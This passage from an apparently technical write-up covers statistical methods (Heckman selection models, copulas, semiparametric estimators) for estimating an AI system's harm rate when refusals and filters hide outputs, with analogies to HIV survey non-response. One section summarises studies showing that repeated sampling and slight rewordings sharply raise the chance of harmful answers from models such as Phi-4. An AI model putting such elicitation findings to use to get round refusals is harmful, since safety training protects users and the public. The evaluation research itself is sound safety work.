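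The assumption that the strict filter hides everything the lenient one hides is safe if both thresholds apply to the same score. The operator can confirm it by logging the score and checking what each threshold would have hidden. The assumption is much less safe for two different filters. For example, a new filter might hide 25% of all requests that the old one answered, and release 5% of all requests that the old one hid. If 10% of the newly hidden requests and 17.2% of the newly released ones were harmful, the totals would match those in the table and the formula would still give 8.2%, which isn't the harm rate of either group.

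A filter trial also reveals little about refusals that the model writes itself. If the model would decline a prompt at either threshold, the answer it would otherwise have given stays hidden in both arms. Estimating the harm rate for a system with no refusals at all therefore depends even more on extrapolation than estimating it for a system with no filter.

### Filter releases, outages and deployments

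Operators often release a new filter to some regions or customers before others. Such a *staggered release* resembles the trial, and the log may already contain one. The comparison can be misleading if the filter ships with a new model. Suppose the strict filter in the example arrived with a model that produces a quarter fewer harmful answers. Only 1.07% of requests would then be visible and harmful. The formula would give 10% for the requests between the thresholds, which looks unremarkable, and the probit would put the no-refusal rate at about 6%. The true rates would be 5% for the old model and 3.75% for the new one, so the 6% estimate would be too high for both.

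Larger violations can produce impossible values. If the new filter hid 11% of requests instead of 10% and visible harm fell from 3.06% to 1.5%, the extra hidden requests would need a harm rate of 156%. Kline and Walters note that other researchers have proposed treating such values as a sign of an invalid instrument. A maximum-likelihood model keeps every probability between 0 and 1, which can hide the problem, so the analyst should also calculate the simple ratio.

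A more sensitive check uses requests that neither filter affects, such as those with risk scores far below both thresholds. Their harm rate should be the same before and after the release. In the first case it would have fallen by a quarter, revealing the model change even though the ratio looked normal. This check needs enough harmful answers among low-scoring requests, and it could miss a model that became safer only on risky prompts. Comparing regions in the same week also helps, because it removes the effect of traffic changes common to all of them.

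An outage that drops requests at random is a poor instrument, even though it is unrelated to what users ask, because it doesn't change which requests get refused. In the original example log, 80% of requests get answers, and 2.6% of those answers are harmful. If an outage hid a random fifth of the answers, 64% of requests would have visible outputs, still with a harm rate of 2.6%. Because visibility would fall without any change in the harm rate, a selection model that used the outage as its instrument would estimate ρ as zero and the no-refusal rate as 2.6%, however harmful the refused requests were.

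If timeouts mostly cut off long answers and harmful answers tend to be longer, busy periods will also have less visible harm. The model would then estimate a negative ρ even if refusals were unrelated to harm. The analyst can check for this by comparing the lengths of completed answers in busy and quiet periods. A *filter* outage is more useful, provided the system lets requests through when the filter is down, because it briefly shows what the filter normally hides. But people who want to misuse the system may hear about the outage, and a rise in average risk scores while it lasts would suggest that they had.

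Different deployments of a model often have different refusal rules. A children's tutoring app may refuse far more than a tool for security researchers, but their users also ask for different things, so the deployment is clearly linked to harm. Adjusting for language, topic and customer type weakens that link, but it can also remove most of the useful variation in refusal rules. If every security customer has the loose rules and every school has the strict ones, the recorded features determine the rules almost completely.

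*What No First Stage Can Detect* (2026) studies this problem in linear instrumental-variable models. The usual test of an instrument's strength can give excellent results even when the instrument is almost determined by the recorded features, because the instrument may be picking up a nonlinear effect of those features. A flexible model that predicts the deployment from the features can detect this. If it predicts almost perfectly, little independent variation is left. A poor prediction doesn't show that the instrument is valid, because users may still differ in ways the log doesn't record.

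Deployment rules are therefore the weakest of these candidates, unless the operator changes the rules within one deployment. Two customers with similar users and different default settings might be comparable, but the operator would need to know why the settings differed.

### Interviewers in HIV surveys

Analysts of national HIV surveys have used the interviewer's identity as an instrument, much as Reniers and colleagues used the hospital counsellor's. Some interviewers are better than others at persuading people to take a blood test, and the surveys record who conducted each interview.

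McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues (2015), in *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates*, explain that survey interviewers work in particular regions and that organisers tend to match them to participants by sex and language. They argue that assignment is probably random once the model accounts for these characteristics. This assumption is easier to defend for surveys than for AI deployments, because interviewers don't choose their participants and the surveys record the main reasons for each match.

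The first striking result came from Zambia's 2007 survey, where the selection model raised the estimated HIV rate among men from 12% to 21%. Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, repeated the analysis and extended it to other surveys. Their abstract mentions six national surveys, but the methods and results cover five. They also tried a "multi-stage" method, which models the steps between finding a person and getting a blood sample separately. The results for men were as follows:

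| Survey | Measured HIV rate | Original method | Multi-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia 2007 | 12.3% | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| Swaziland 2006–07 | 19.7% | 26.6% | 23.9% |
| Zimbabwe 2005–06 | 14.8% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Lesotho 2004–05 | 18.9% | 18.6% | 19.9% |
| Lesotho 2009–10 | 18.5% | 20.2% | 19.9% |

The validation reproduced the Zambian result, and the two methods mostly agreed, but nobody knew the true rates to check them against. Both methods also rely on interviewer identity and normal errors, so a flaw in either assumption could bias both in the same way. Clark and Houle acknowledge that each method makes untestable assumptions and that their confidence intervals ignore the uncertainty in ρ.

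Lesotho's two surveys provide a partial check. Between the first and the second, coverage rose from 71% to 88% of men and from 82% to 94% of women, yet the measured HIV rates barely changed. Clark and Houle take this as a sign that refusals caused little bias in the earlier survey, and the model's corrections for that survey are small. Their inference assumes that the underlying HIV rates were stable over those five years.

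The corrections for the later survey are harder to explain. Far fewer people were missing, so the corrections should have been smaller, but the original method raised the HIV rate among women from 26.7% to 29.5%. If only 6% of women were missing, about 73% of the missing women would need to have HIV to produce that increase. This figure is rough because the measured and corrected rates use different survey weights. Clark and Houle report that the model had difficulty converging on this survey, and its estimate seems unreliable given how high the implied rate is.

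McGovern and colleagues trace several such failures to how analysts had entered the interviewers into the model. Giving each interviewer a separate coefficient, known as a fixed effect, doesn't work when an interviewer's participants all consented or all refused, or when one interviewer handles everyone who speaks a certain language in a certain region. Analysts had therefore pooled these interviewers with any who had completed fewer than 50 interviews, treating them all as equally persuasive. In Zambia, where 89 interviewers sought consent, the median number of interviews per interviewer was only 25.

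Their alternative treats interviewers' persuasiveness as a *random effect*, drawn from a common distribution. A probit for consent first estimates how much more or less often each interviewer gets consent than the participants' characteristics would predict. That single number replaces the 89 separate indicators in the selection equation. The model also includes the average characteristics of each interviewer's participants, in case persuasive interviewers had worked with different kinds of people. It is simple enough to refit on resampled data, so the confidence interval can include the uncertainty about ρ.

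For Zambian men, the estimated HIV rate fell from 20.1% with fixed effects to 16.3% with random effects. The survey and instrument were the same, and only the coding of the interviewers had changed. The ordinary interval around the new estimate was 15.3% to 17.3%, but the resampled interval was 11.0% to 18.4%. The wider interval excludes the earlier estimate of 20.1% but includes 12.1%, the rate among men who took the test, so the data no longer rule out the possibility that refusals had no effect. McGovern and colleagues caution that errors in estimating each interviewer's persuasiveness may have pulled the new figure down.

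In Ghana, where about 1.6% of tested men had HIV, the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of ρ was close to 1, which implied that almost nobody who refused had the virus. McGovern and colleagues instead averaged over all values of ρ, weighting each by how well it fitted the data, and got a ρ of about 0.6. The estimated HIV rate was 1.4% either way. Harm in AI logs is often at least this rare, so estimates of ρ at the edge of its range may be common there too.

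If human reviewers decide which flagged answers to release, they might be a direct counterpart to interviewers. Automated filters usually have only a few versions or thresholds, and a random effect estimated from three filters would mean very little. Clark and Houle's advice to record details of fieldworkers and logistics still applies. An operator should log the filter version, threshold and risk score for every request, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

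### Judges and loan officers

Research on selective labels uses judges and loan officers in much the same way. A lenient judge may release a defendant whom a strict judge would detain, so the lenient judge's cases include some outcomes that the strict judge's do not. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, compare how earlier studies used this variation. Some reported a single value from the range that the data allow. Others extrapolated across judges to estimate what would happen if judges detained no one, much as the two-arm example extrapolates to zero refusals. Rambachan and colleagues use the assignment of decision-makers to bound the difference between observed and unobserved cases.

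Chen and colleagues offer both bounds and an exact formula. The bounds run from the highest lower bound across decision-makers to the lowest upper bound, which gives 3.06% to 13.06% for the filter trial. The formula divides the covariance between the decision-maker and visible harm by the covariance between the decision-maker and visibility. With two filters, this is the same 8.2% ratio calculated earlier, but here it estimates the harm rate for *all* requests, which is actually 5%.

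The exact formula also assumes that the unrecorded causes of harm are unrelated to how much the choice of decision-maker affects visibility. This would hold, for instance, if the stricter filter reduced every request's chance of an answer by the same amount, whether the request was for a recipe or a bomb design. But changing a filter's threshold affects only borderline requests, which in the example are four times as harmful as those that always get an answer. Chen and colleagues call the assumption very strong and often implausible.

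Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on 10,459 approved home-loan applications with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of applications these officers rejected. Classifiers trained with the bounds were more accurate than those trained with the exact formula, even when the simulation satisfied the formula's extra assumption. The researchers suggest this is because the ratio of covariances is hard to estimate. The result supports using the bounds, but the test measured how well classifiers predicted repayment, so it doesn't show how accurately either method would estimate an overall rate.

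The assumption that a strict judge detains everyone a lenient one would is also hard to defend. Rambachan and colleagues consider it particularly unlikely for randomly assigned decision-makers. One judge may be tougher on drug cases and another on violence, even if one of them detains more people overall. With two thresholds on a single risk score, the stricter threshold always blocks everything the looser one does, but the assumption can fail when an operator compares filters from two companies. The range of 3.06% to 13.06% would still hold even then, because each arm's bounds are valid whatever the other filter hides.

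## When prompt difficulty breaks normality and independence

The Heckman model can allow for prompt difficulty that drives both refusal and harm, because its parameter ρ represents the resulting correlation between the two errors. The model fails when difficulty isn't normally distributed, or when its effects differ between topics or filter settings. Both seem likely for AI refusals. Non-normal difficulty alone can make the model's estimate of the no-refusal harm rate badly wrong, even when the model fits a randomised filter trial perfectly.

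### Difficulty as a shared cause

Let *D* be the part of a prompt's difficulty that the recorded features miss, such as phrasing that suggests a real target. Each error then has a part that comes from *D* and a part that is separate noise:

$$u_1 = aD + e_1, \qquad u_2 = -bD + e_2$$

A difficult prompt makes harm more likely, so *a* is positive, and makes an answer less likely, so *b* is positive too. Suppose *D* has variance 1, the noise terms are independent of *D* and of each other, and each error has a total variance of 1. The correlation between the errors is then

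$$\rho = -ab$$

When *a* and *b* are both 0.7, ρ is −0.49, close to its value in the two-arm filter trial. If the log recorded *D*, the analyst could adjust for it, and the remaining errors would be uncorrelated.

The errors are jointly normal if and only if *D*, *e*₁ and *e*₂ are all normal. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that when the sum of two independent variables is normal, both variables must be normal. Adding noise to an irregular *D* can make the sum approximately normal, but only if the noise is large compared with *D*.

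*D* is plausibly normal if many small details of a prompt add up to its difficulty. This is less plausible if difficulty mostly reflects one fact, such as whether the user wants to hurt someone. Traffic would then contain a large group of requests with low *D*, a small group with high *D* and few in between. Even an approximately normal *D* may not be good enough, because harm is rare and refused prompts tend to have the most extreme values of *D*, where the approximation is usually worst.

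### Dangerous requests and hard ones

"Difficulty" can also combine two traits that affect harm in opposite directions. One is danger, or how much damage a good answer could do, and the other is technical difficulty, or how hard a good answer is to write. Danger raises both refusal and harm. Technical difficulty may also raise refusal, since a request for a detailed synthesis route looks more alarming than a request for an insult, but it lowers the chance that the model writes a competent harmful answer. If the grading rule requires working instructions, a failed attempt counts as harmless.

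Let *T* be technical difficulty, independent of danger *D*. If it lowers the harm error by *cT* and the visibility error by *dT*, the correlation becomes

$$\rho = -ab + cd$$

With *a* = *b* = 0.7 and *c* = *d* = 0.4, ρ is −0.33 instead of −0.49. On topics where the model is rarely competent, ρ could be positive. For example, it is +0.23 with *a* = *b* = 0.5, *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.6, so the refused requests would have been safer than similar answered ones. A more capable model fails less often on hard requests, which makes *c* smaller and ρ more negative. An analyst who reuses an old model's ρ for its successor could therefore underestimate the harm among refused requests.

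*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) labels prompts and responses separately, using 1,250 responses and four categories of harm. The separate labels distinguish harmful from safe answers to harmful prompts, and also identify harmful answers to prompts that were safe in that category. When both the violent prompt and its answer were harmful, 68.4% of the answers got the top relevance rating, below the overall rate. Relevance isn't the same as competence, but the result suggests that some answers labeled harmful would be of limited use to the person asking.

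### Three meanings of independence

"The independence assumption" could mean any of three things, only two of which are assumptions of the model.

The two errors don't have to be independent of each other. If they were, ρ would be zero and the analyst wouldn't need a selection model.

The errors must be independent of the recorded features and the instrument. *Estimation in a Generalization of Bivariate Probit Models with Dummy Endogenous Regressors* (Han and Lee, 2019) states this condition for a closely related pair of equations. In a refusal log, the unrecorded causes of refusal and harm must therefore have the same joint distribution for every topic, language and filter setting.

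Difficulty violates this condition if it matters more for some topics than for others. In the tagged example log, a ρ of −0.5 within both tags gives a no-refusal rate of about 8.7%. The rate is 8.2% if ρ is −0.5 for risky prompts and zero for ordinary ones, and 6.0% if those values are swapped. The log fits all three versions equally well, so an analyst who uses one ρ for every topic does so without evidence.

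Differences like this occur in wage data. *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Luo, 2018) lets the correlation vary between groups of British workers, using data from 1978 to 2013. Single men with jobs tended to have higher potential wages than similar men without jobs, while the reverse was true among married women. A model with one ρ for everybody would have missed this difference.

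Topic-specific filter thresholds cause a similar problem. Suppose the strict setting tightens the threshold a lot for computer security but not at all for cooking. A selection equation with a single filter coefficient gives both topics the same shift, so the difference goes into the error, which then depends on the topic and the filter. The analyst can fix this by adding a term for each combination of topic and setting. Han and Lee also show that independence only has to hold within groups if every part of the model can differ between groups. For a refusal log, that means fitting a separate model for each topic, which requires filter variation and enough harmful answers in every topic. Neither remedy works if the thresholds depend on something that the log doesn't record.

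The third meaning is independence between records, which the usual likelihood assumes. Retries and repeat users violate it and, as noted earlier, make the confidence interval too narrow. If each user sends *m* requests and the correlation between requests from the same user is κ, the variance of an average grows by a factor of roughly

$$1 + (m-1)\kappa$$

With 20 requests per user and a κ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the standard error is 1.7 times as large. The filter trial's interval of 4.7% to 5.3% would widen to about 4.5% to 5.5%. Clustered standard errors make this adjustment by treating all of a user's requests as one unit. They don't remove any bias caused by topic-specific difficulty.

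### Two kinds of traffic with the same visible counts

The filter trial shows how much the estimated harm rate can depend on assuming normality. Its lenient arm hid 10% of requests and left 3.06% visible and harmful. Its strict arm hid 30% and left 1.42% visible and harmful. The normal model fits these figures exactly and estimates a harm rate of 5% without refusals.

Suppose the traffic mixes ordinary requests, which would produce harmful answers 0.5% of the time, with hostile ones, which would do so 60% of the time. The log doesn't record which requests are hostile. Within each group, refusal is independent of harm, so the only unrecorded difficulty is whether a request is hostile.

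Let *w* be the share of all requests that are both hostile and visible. In the lenient arm, 90% of requests are visible, so

$$0.60\,w + 0.005\,(0.90 - w) = 0.0306$$

which gives *w* = 4.39%. The same calculation for the strict arm gives 1.80%. These equations involve only visible requests, so they say nothing about how many hostile requests there are in total. Any hostile share from 4.39%, where the lenient filter hides none of them, to 14.39%, where it hides nothing else, fits the trial. Two possibilities within that range are:

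| | 6% of requests hostile | 14% of requests hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests refused, lenient filter | 26.9% | 68.7% |
| Hostile requests refused, strict filter | 70.0% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary requests refused, lenient filter | 8.9% | 0.45% |
| Ordinary requests refused, strict filter | 27.4% | 20.7% |
| Visible and harmful, lenient filter | 3.06% | 3.06% |
| Visible and harmful, strict filter | 1.42% | 1.42% |
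| Harm rate among requests hidden in both arms | 10.1% | 57.7% |
| True no-refusal rate | 4.1% | 8.8% |

The second column can be checked by counting harmful answers in arms of 100,000 requests, each with 14,000 hostile requests and 86,000 ordinary ones. The lenient filter lets through 4,387 hostile requests, which produce 2,632 harmful answers, and 85,613 ordinary requests, which produce 428. The total is 3,060, or 3.06% of all requests. The strict filter lets through 1,798 hostile requests, which produce 1,079 harmful answers, and 68,202 ordinary requests, which produce 341. The total is 1,420, or 1.42%.

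An operator with a 5% limit would see an estimate at the limit, while the true rate could be well below or well above it. In both cases, the true rate lies outside the normal model's interval of 4.7% to 5.3%.

The failure comes from the normal model's assumption about how refusal and harm are related. The trial has no flaw, and the filter threshold is a valid instrument. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that a normal distribution can describe *any* pair of errors if ρ may vary from point to point. For a yes-or-no harm label, this means a separate ρ for each filter threshold. If 6% of requests are hostile, ρ is about −0.41 at the strict threshold and −0.29 at the lenient one. If 14% are hostile, ρ is about −0.7 at the strict threshold and −0.85 at the lenient one.

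The trial gives two visible-harm shares, but there are three unknowns: the no-refusal rate and ρ at each threshold. The normal model gives a single answer because it assumes the two values of ρ are equal. Chernozhukov and colleagues call this condition selection exclusion. Random assignment doesn't guarantee it, and it is a separate assumption from the usual requirement that the filter has no other link to harm.

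The Heckman model also assumes that harm keeps changing in the same direction as requests become more likely to be refused. Kline and Walters show that a class of two-step models shares this assumption. In the trial, requests that only the strict filter hides are more harmful than those that both filters let through, so these models imply that the requests both filters hide are even more harmful. Real filters may not follow this pattern. If only 4.5% of requests were hostile, the requests that both filters hide would have a harm rate of about 1.2%, and the no-refusal rate would be 3.2%. This could happen if the filter gave its highest risk scores to harmless prompts full of alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer process.

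### What a third filter setting can test

With only two settings, the normal model fits any plausible pair of results, so a good fit is not evidence for the model. A third setting can test the model, because it might not fit all three results. *Correcting sample selection bias with categorical outcomes* (Boussim, 2025) makes this point for a related method, where two instrument values are enough to produce an estimate and any others can serve as tests.

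Suppose the operator adds an arm that hides 20% of requests. The normal model predicts that 2.08% of all requests will be visible and harmful. The original example log has the same figures because it matches the same values of ρ and the no-refusal rate. With 100,000 requests in each arm, the combined sampling error in the prediction and the new result is about ±0.11 percentage points, so a result of 2.3% would be clear evidence against the model. It wouldn't identify the cause, because a filter that changes the answers could produce the same mismatch.

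The models compared earlier are hard to tell apart using this arm. If harm rises in a straight line from the most readily answered requests to the most readily refused, visible harm in the third arm should be 2.17%. Distinguishing that from 2.08% would take about three times as many requests per arm.

Passing the test doesn't validate the extrapolation to zero refusals, because both mixtures of ordinary and hostile requests can pass it exactly. If 6% of requests are hostile, the mixture passes if the middle filter refuses 52.9% of hostile requests and 17.9% of ordinary ones. If 14% are hostile, the corresponding refusal rates are 79.8% and 10.3%. All four rates lie between those of the lenient and strict filters, so none would look strange. All three settings would match the normal model, but the true rate could still be 4.1% or 8.8%.

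The looser arm from the previous section, which hides only 5% of requests, is a better test. The normal model predicts about 3.8% visible harm there. If 14% of all requests were hostile, at least 5.8% would be visible and harmful, because the hidden 5% could account for at most 3 percentage points of harm. The operator would notice a difference that large. If 6% were hostile, visible harm could be from 3.1% to 4.0%, so the normal model might pass this test too. But hiding only 5% of requests also narrows the worst-case bounds to a width of 5 percentage points, which limits the error whether or not the model is right.

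### Copula models

An analyst who doubts the normal model can replace it with another way of linking the errors. A *copula* is a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. It lets the analyst model the chance of an answer and the chance of harm as before, then choose how they depend on each other. The probability that an output is visible and harmful becomes

$$P(S_i=1, Y_i=1) = C\big(\Phi(x_i\beta),\, \Phi(z_i\gamma);\, \theta\big)$$

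where *C* is the copula and θ sets the strength and direction of the dependence. The Gaussian copula gives the usual probit with sample selection. The Frank copula is a common alternative:

$$C(p,v;\theta) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\left[1+\frac{(e^{-\theta p}-1)(e^{-\theta v}-1)}{e^{-\theta}-1}\right]$$

In the trial, *p* is the no-refusal rate and *v* is the visible share, 0.9 or 0.7. A θ of −3.8 and a no-refusal rate of 4.4% reproduce both arms. The Frank copula links extreme cases less tightly than the Gaussian one. A Clayton copula can do the opposite if the analyst rotates it so that the most harmful requests are also the most refused. All three fit the two arms exactly:

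| Copula | No-refusal rate | Predicted visible harm when 20% of requests are hidden | Predicted visible harm when 5% are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 4.4% | 2.10% | 3.7% |
| Gaussian (the normal model) | 5.0% | 2.08% | 3.8% |
| Rotated Clayton | 6.3% | 2.01% | 4.1% |

The three estimates differ by almost two percentage points, but 100,000 requests per arm at the 20% setting probably wouldn't be enough to tell the copulas apart. The 5% setting could help rule out the Clayton copula, but it would still be difficult to distinguish the other two.

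Some copulas can't fit the trial at all. Boussim uses a logistic copula whose association parameter must lie between −1 and 1, but fitting the trial would require a value of about −5.4. This copula allows only fairly weak dependence, so it could be a poor choice for modeling refusals, because filters are designed to refuse harmful requests.

Han and Lee found in simulations that the choice of copula mattered little, as long as the true copula belonged to a broad class. Wrong assumptions about each error's own distribution mattered more. Their result may not carry over to refusals. They study the effect of a yes-or-no treatment, such as having health insurance, and their data include outcomes for both treated and untreated people. A refusal log has no outcomes for the hidden requests, so they have to be inferred using the copula.

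HIV surveys are a real application in which many outcomes are missing. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* (McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen, 2018) studies a 2010 survey in rural South Africa in which only 45% of 16,947 women agreed to an HIV test. During the last ten weeks, interviewers gave a food voucher worth 50 rand to the first person they met in each household, whether or not that person took the test. Among women who received a voucher, 58% took the test, compared with 42% of those who didn't.

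People who tested after receiving a voucher were more likely to have HIV than those who tested without one. This suggests that people who would normally refuse had higher rates of infection, much as a looser filter can reveal more harmful requests. The researchers used the voucher, the interviewer's identity, or both as instruments. Their estimates for women were:

| Method | Interviewer as instrument (95% interval) | Voucher as instrument (95% interval) | Both (95% interval) |
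|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | 35% (31–39) | 33% (23–42) | 35% (31–39) |
| Frank copula | 37% (33–41) | 39% (31–47) | 37% (33–41) |

The rate among women who took the test was 27% (26–28), and filling in the missing results from recorded characteristics raised it only to 28% (28–29). The correction for unrecorded causes therefore changed the estimate much more than the choice of copula did. The Frank copula gave higher estimates than the normal model here but gives a lower one in the filter trial, so an analyst can't assume the normal model errs in a particular direction.

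For men, the choice of instrument changed the estimated HIV rate more than the choice of copula did. With interviewers as the instrument, the normal model estimated a rate of 20% and the best-fitting copula 21%. With the voucher as the instrument, the estimates were 28% and 33%, with intervals about 30 percentage points wide. Only a third of men had taken the HIV test.

The voucher wasn't randomly assigned. Recipients resembled other residents once the analysis accounted for the month, but the first person an interviewer met at home could have differed from the rest of the household in ways the survey didn't record. Nobody knew the true HIV rate, so the study can't show which estimate was closest.

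McGovern and colleagues chose the Frank copula because it had the lowest Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. In the filter trial, all three copulas would have the same score, since each fits perfectly with the same number of parameters. The survey had more features and interviewers to compare, but it had no HIV results for the women who refused, and McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes the true error structure. The copulas they considered are all smooth functions with a single dependence parameter, so agreement between them doesn't rule out a population that consists of two very different groups.

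A copula model for the same site's 2009 survey gave similar results for women. *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* (McGovern, Marra and colleagues, 2015) estimated that 33% (27–40) of women had HIV, compared with 24% of the women tested. The study also used interviewers as the instrument, so it isn't an independent check on whether that instrument is valid.

### What repeated sampling shows about difficulty

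Researchers can learn how prompt difficulty is distributed by sending a model each prompt many times. This separates noise, which makes answers to the same prompt vary, from difficulty, which causes stable differences between prompts. Several recent studies have done this, mostly with small open models and prompts designed to be harmful.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, 20 times each, at different levels of output randomness. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of prompts got the same label all 20 times, and 14% got their most common label fewer than 16 times. The model therefore refused most prompts consistently, but its responses to a smaller group varied.

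A large group of stable refusals isn't by itself evidence of two separate groups of prompts, because normally distributed difficulty can produce the same pattern. Suppose difficulty is normal, it accounts for 90% of the variance in the refusal error, and the model refuses 83% of the time, as Llama did. Then about 70% of prompts would get the same decision in all 20 runs. The comparison is rough, because Larsen used three labels and varied the randomness setting.

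The differences between topics are stronger evidence against it. Larsen classed a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. 89% of 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. This suggests that noise matters much more for some topics than for others, so *b*, and therefore ρ, probably differs between topics, which would violate independence between the errors and the features. Some of the instability comes from the judges, though. On two of the models, the share of prompts with any change of label fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen counted only responses on which two judge models agreed.

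The prompt seems to determine most refusals under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used this setting and predicted refusals from a simple linear readout of a model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Given one refused and one answered prompt, the readout ranked the refused one higher more than 99% of the time in all seven models. If *b* is this close to 1, there is little noise to smooth out an irregular *D*, and the selection error is only as close to normal as difficulty is. However, greedy decoding removes almost all sampling noise from refusals. In Larsen's tests at an ordinary level of randomness, 13% to 24% of prompts changed label across five runs.

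The same paper tested prompts that models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. These prompts rarely led to harmful answers, even with very random sampling. This is consistent with a large group of ordinary requests having a low chance of harm, but it doesn't show a gap between that group and the rest.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 responses from each of five models to each of 313 harmful queries. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully under greedy decoding, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 attempts per query. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

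Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the queries without trying to get around the safety training. When Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million. When it was asked how such beliefs "can be most potently spread", the chance was 19%. On the scale of a probit model, that is a shift of 3.9 standard deviations of noise. Of the 25 rewordings, this one had the highest chance, so most would have had smaller effects. Both versions would get the same topic tag, and a measure of meaning would probably place them close together, so much of this difference would remain in *D*.

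A small number of prompts may also account for much of the harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) finds that many prompts have a small but non-zero chance of producing an unwanted output, and that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the prompts with the highest chances. Filters are likely to hide the outputs for those prompts, so the visible records underrepresent the prompts that contribute most to the risk.

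None of these studies measures ρ. Their harm rates count refusals as harmless, so a low rate could mean that a model writes harmless answers or that it almost always refuses. Separating the two would require answers to the same prompts with the refusals removed.

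## Semiparametric estimators of the harm rate

If prompt difficulty isn't normally distributed, an analyst can use a semiparametric estimator, which drops the Heckman model's assumption of normality and estimates the shape of the distribution from the data. It keeps the rest of the model's structure, such as a fixed effect for each recorded feature. Most semiparametric estimators can estimate how harm differs between kinds of prompt, but few can estimate the harm rate itself.

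### Replacing the Mills ratio

Suppose again that graders score each visible answer for severity from 0 to 100. In the normal model, the average severity of visible outputs is *x*β plus a multiple of the inverse Mills ratio. The semiparametric version is

$$E[y_i \mid S_i=1] = \alpha + x_i\beta + g(\pi_i)$$

Here π is the probability that the request is answered, α is the constant term that earlier equations included in *x*β, and *g* is an unknown function. The function *g* measures how much the answered requests with a given π differ in severity from all requests of the same kind.

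Semiparametric estimators drop normality but keep a form of independence, because they assume that selection can bias observed severity only through π, the probability of an answer. Suppose risky prompts under a lenient filter and ordinary prompts under a strict one both have a 70% chance of an answer. The assumption then requires the visible outputs to understate severity by the same number of points in both groups. It fails, as it does in the Heckman model, if unrecorded difficulty matters more for some topics than for others.

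There are two standard ways to deal with *g*. Whitney Newey's *series estimation*, which Das, Newey and Vella extended to models with fewer restrictions on shape, approximates it with a polynomial or similar curve:

1. Estimate π for every request, hidden outputs included, from the recorded features and the instrument.
2. Calculate powers of the estimate, such as π̂, π̂² and π̂³.
3. Regress severity on *x* and these powers, using only the visible outputs.
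4. Adjust the standard errors for the error in π̂.

With a larger log, the analyst can use more powers in the polynomial and so fit a more flexible curve, but the log must also contain many different values of π. With two tags and two filter settings, the analyst has only four average severities from which to estimate one tag effect and a curve that could take a different value at each of the four chances of an answer. If no two chances are equal, the analyst can identify the tag effect only by restricting the curve's shape. The estimate then depends on the choice of polynomial instead of the choice of the normal distribution.

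*Pairwise matching*, which Hyungtaik Ahn and James Powell proposed in 1993, removes *g* instead of estimating it. The analyst estimates π as before, forms pairs of visible outputs, and gives the most weight to pairs with nearly equal π̂. When two outputs have the same π, subtracting one severity from the other cancels *g*:

$$y_i - y_j = (x_i - x_j)\beta + \text{noise}$$

Regressing the severity differences on the feature differences then estimates β. For example, if among prompts with a 70% chance of an answer the visible outputs average 33 points for risky prompts and 5 points for ordinary ones, the risky tag adds 28 points. The filter setting is the instrument, because it gives different kinds of prompt the same chance of an answer.

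### Why the level goes missing

The subtraction also cancels α. Series estimation can't recover α either, because adding five points to α and subtracting five from *g* at every π leaves the predictions for visible outputs unchanged.

In the matching example, the ordinary prompts' average of 5 equals α + *g*(0.7). If *g*(0.7) is −1, then α is 6. With 12% of traffic risky, average severity over all requests is 6 + 0.12 × 28, or about 9.4. If *g*(0.7) is −5, then α is 10 and the average is about 13.4. Both cases fit the visible outputs equally well. The Heckman model can tell them apart only because it assumes that *g* is a multiple of the Mills ratio, which has a known value at every π.

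These estimators can therefore show which prompt features make answers more severe, but a harm rate also depends on the intercept, which the correction term absorbs when the analyst estimates the slopes. Pan (2023), in *On semiparametric estimation of the intercept of the sample selection model*, gives this as the reason the literature has relatively neglected the intercept.

### Identification at infinity

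We know that *g*(1) = 0 without assuming a distribution, because refusals can't bias the severity of a request that is certain to get an answer. Gary Chamberlain used this idea in 1986 and called it *identification at infinity*, because in a model with unbounded errors the chance of an answer reaches 1 only when the selection total, *z*γ, is infinite.

Heckman turned it into an estimator in 1990. The analyst first estimates the slopes, then averages what they leave unexplained over visible outputs whose selection total is above a cut-off *t*:

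$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_i S_i\,(y_i - x_i\hat\beta)\,1\{z_i\hat\gamma > t\}}{\sum_i S_i\,1\{z_i\hat\gamma > t\}}$$

Adding the average of *x*β̂ over all requests gives the overall severity. In 1998, Donald Andrews and Marcia Schafgans replaced the sharp cut-off with weights that rise gradually from 0 to 1, which made the estimator's statistical properties easier to derive.

A higher cut-off reduces bias but also reduces precision, because fewer requests qualify. In the earlier severity example, where the coefficient on the Mills ratio was −5, visible outputs for requests with a 90% chance of an answer are about 1 point too mild on average. At 99%, the error is about 0.1 points. Pan notes that researchers typically report results for several cut-offs chosen by simple rules, which lack a theoretical justification and may lead to contradictory conclusions.

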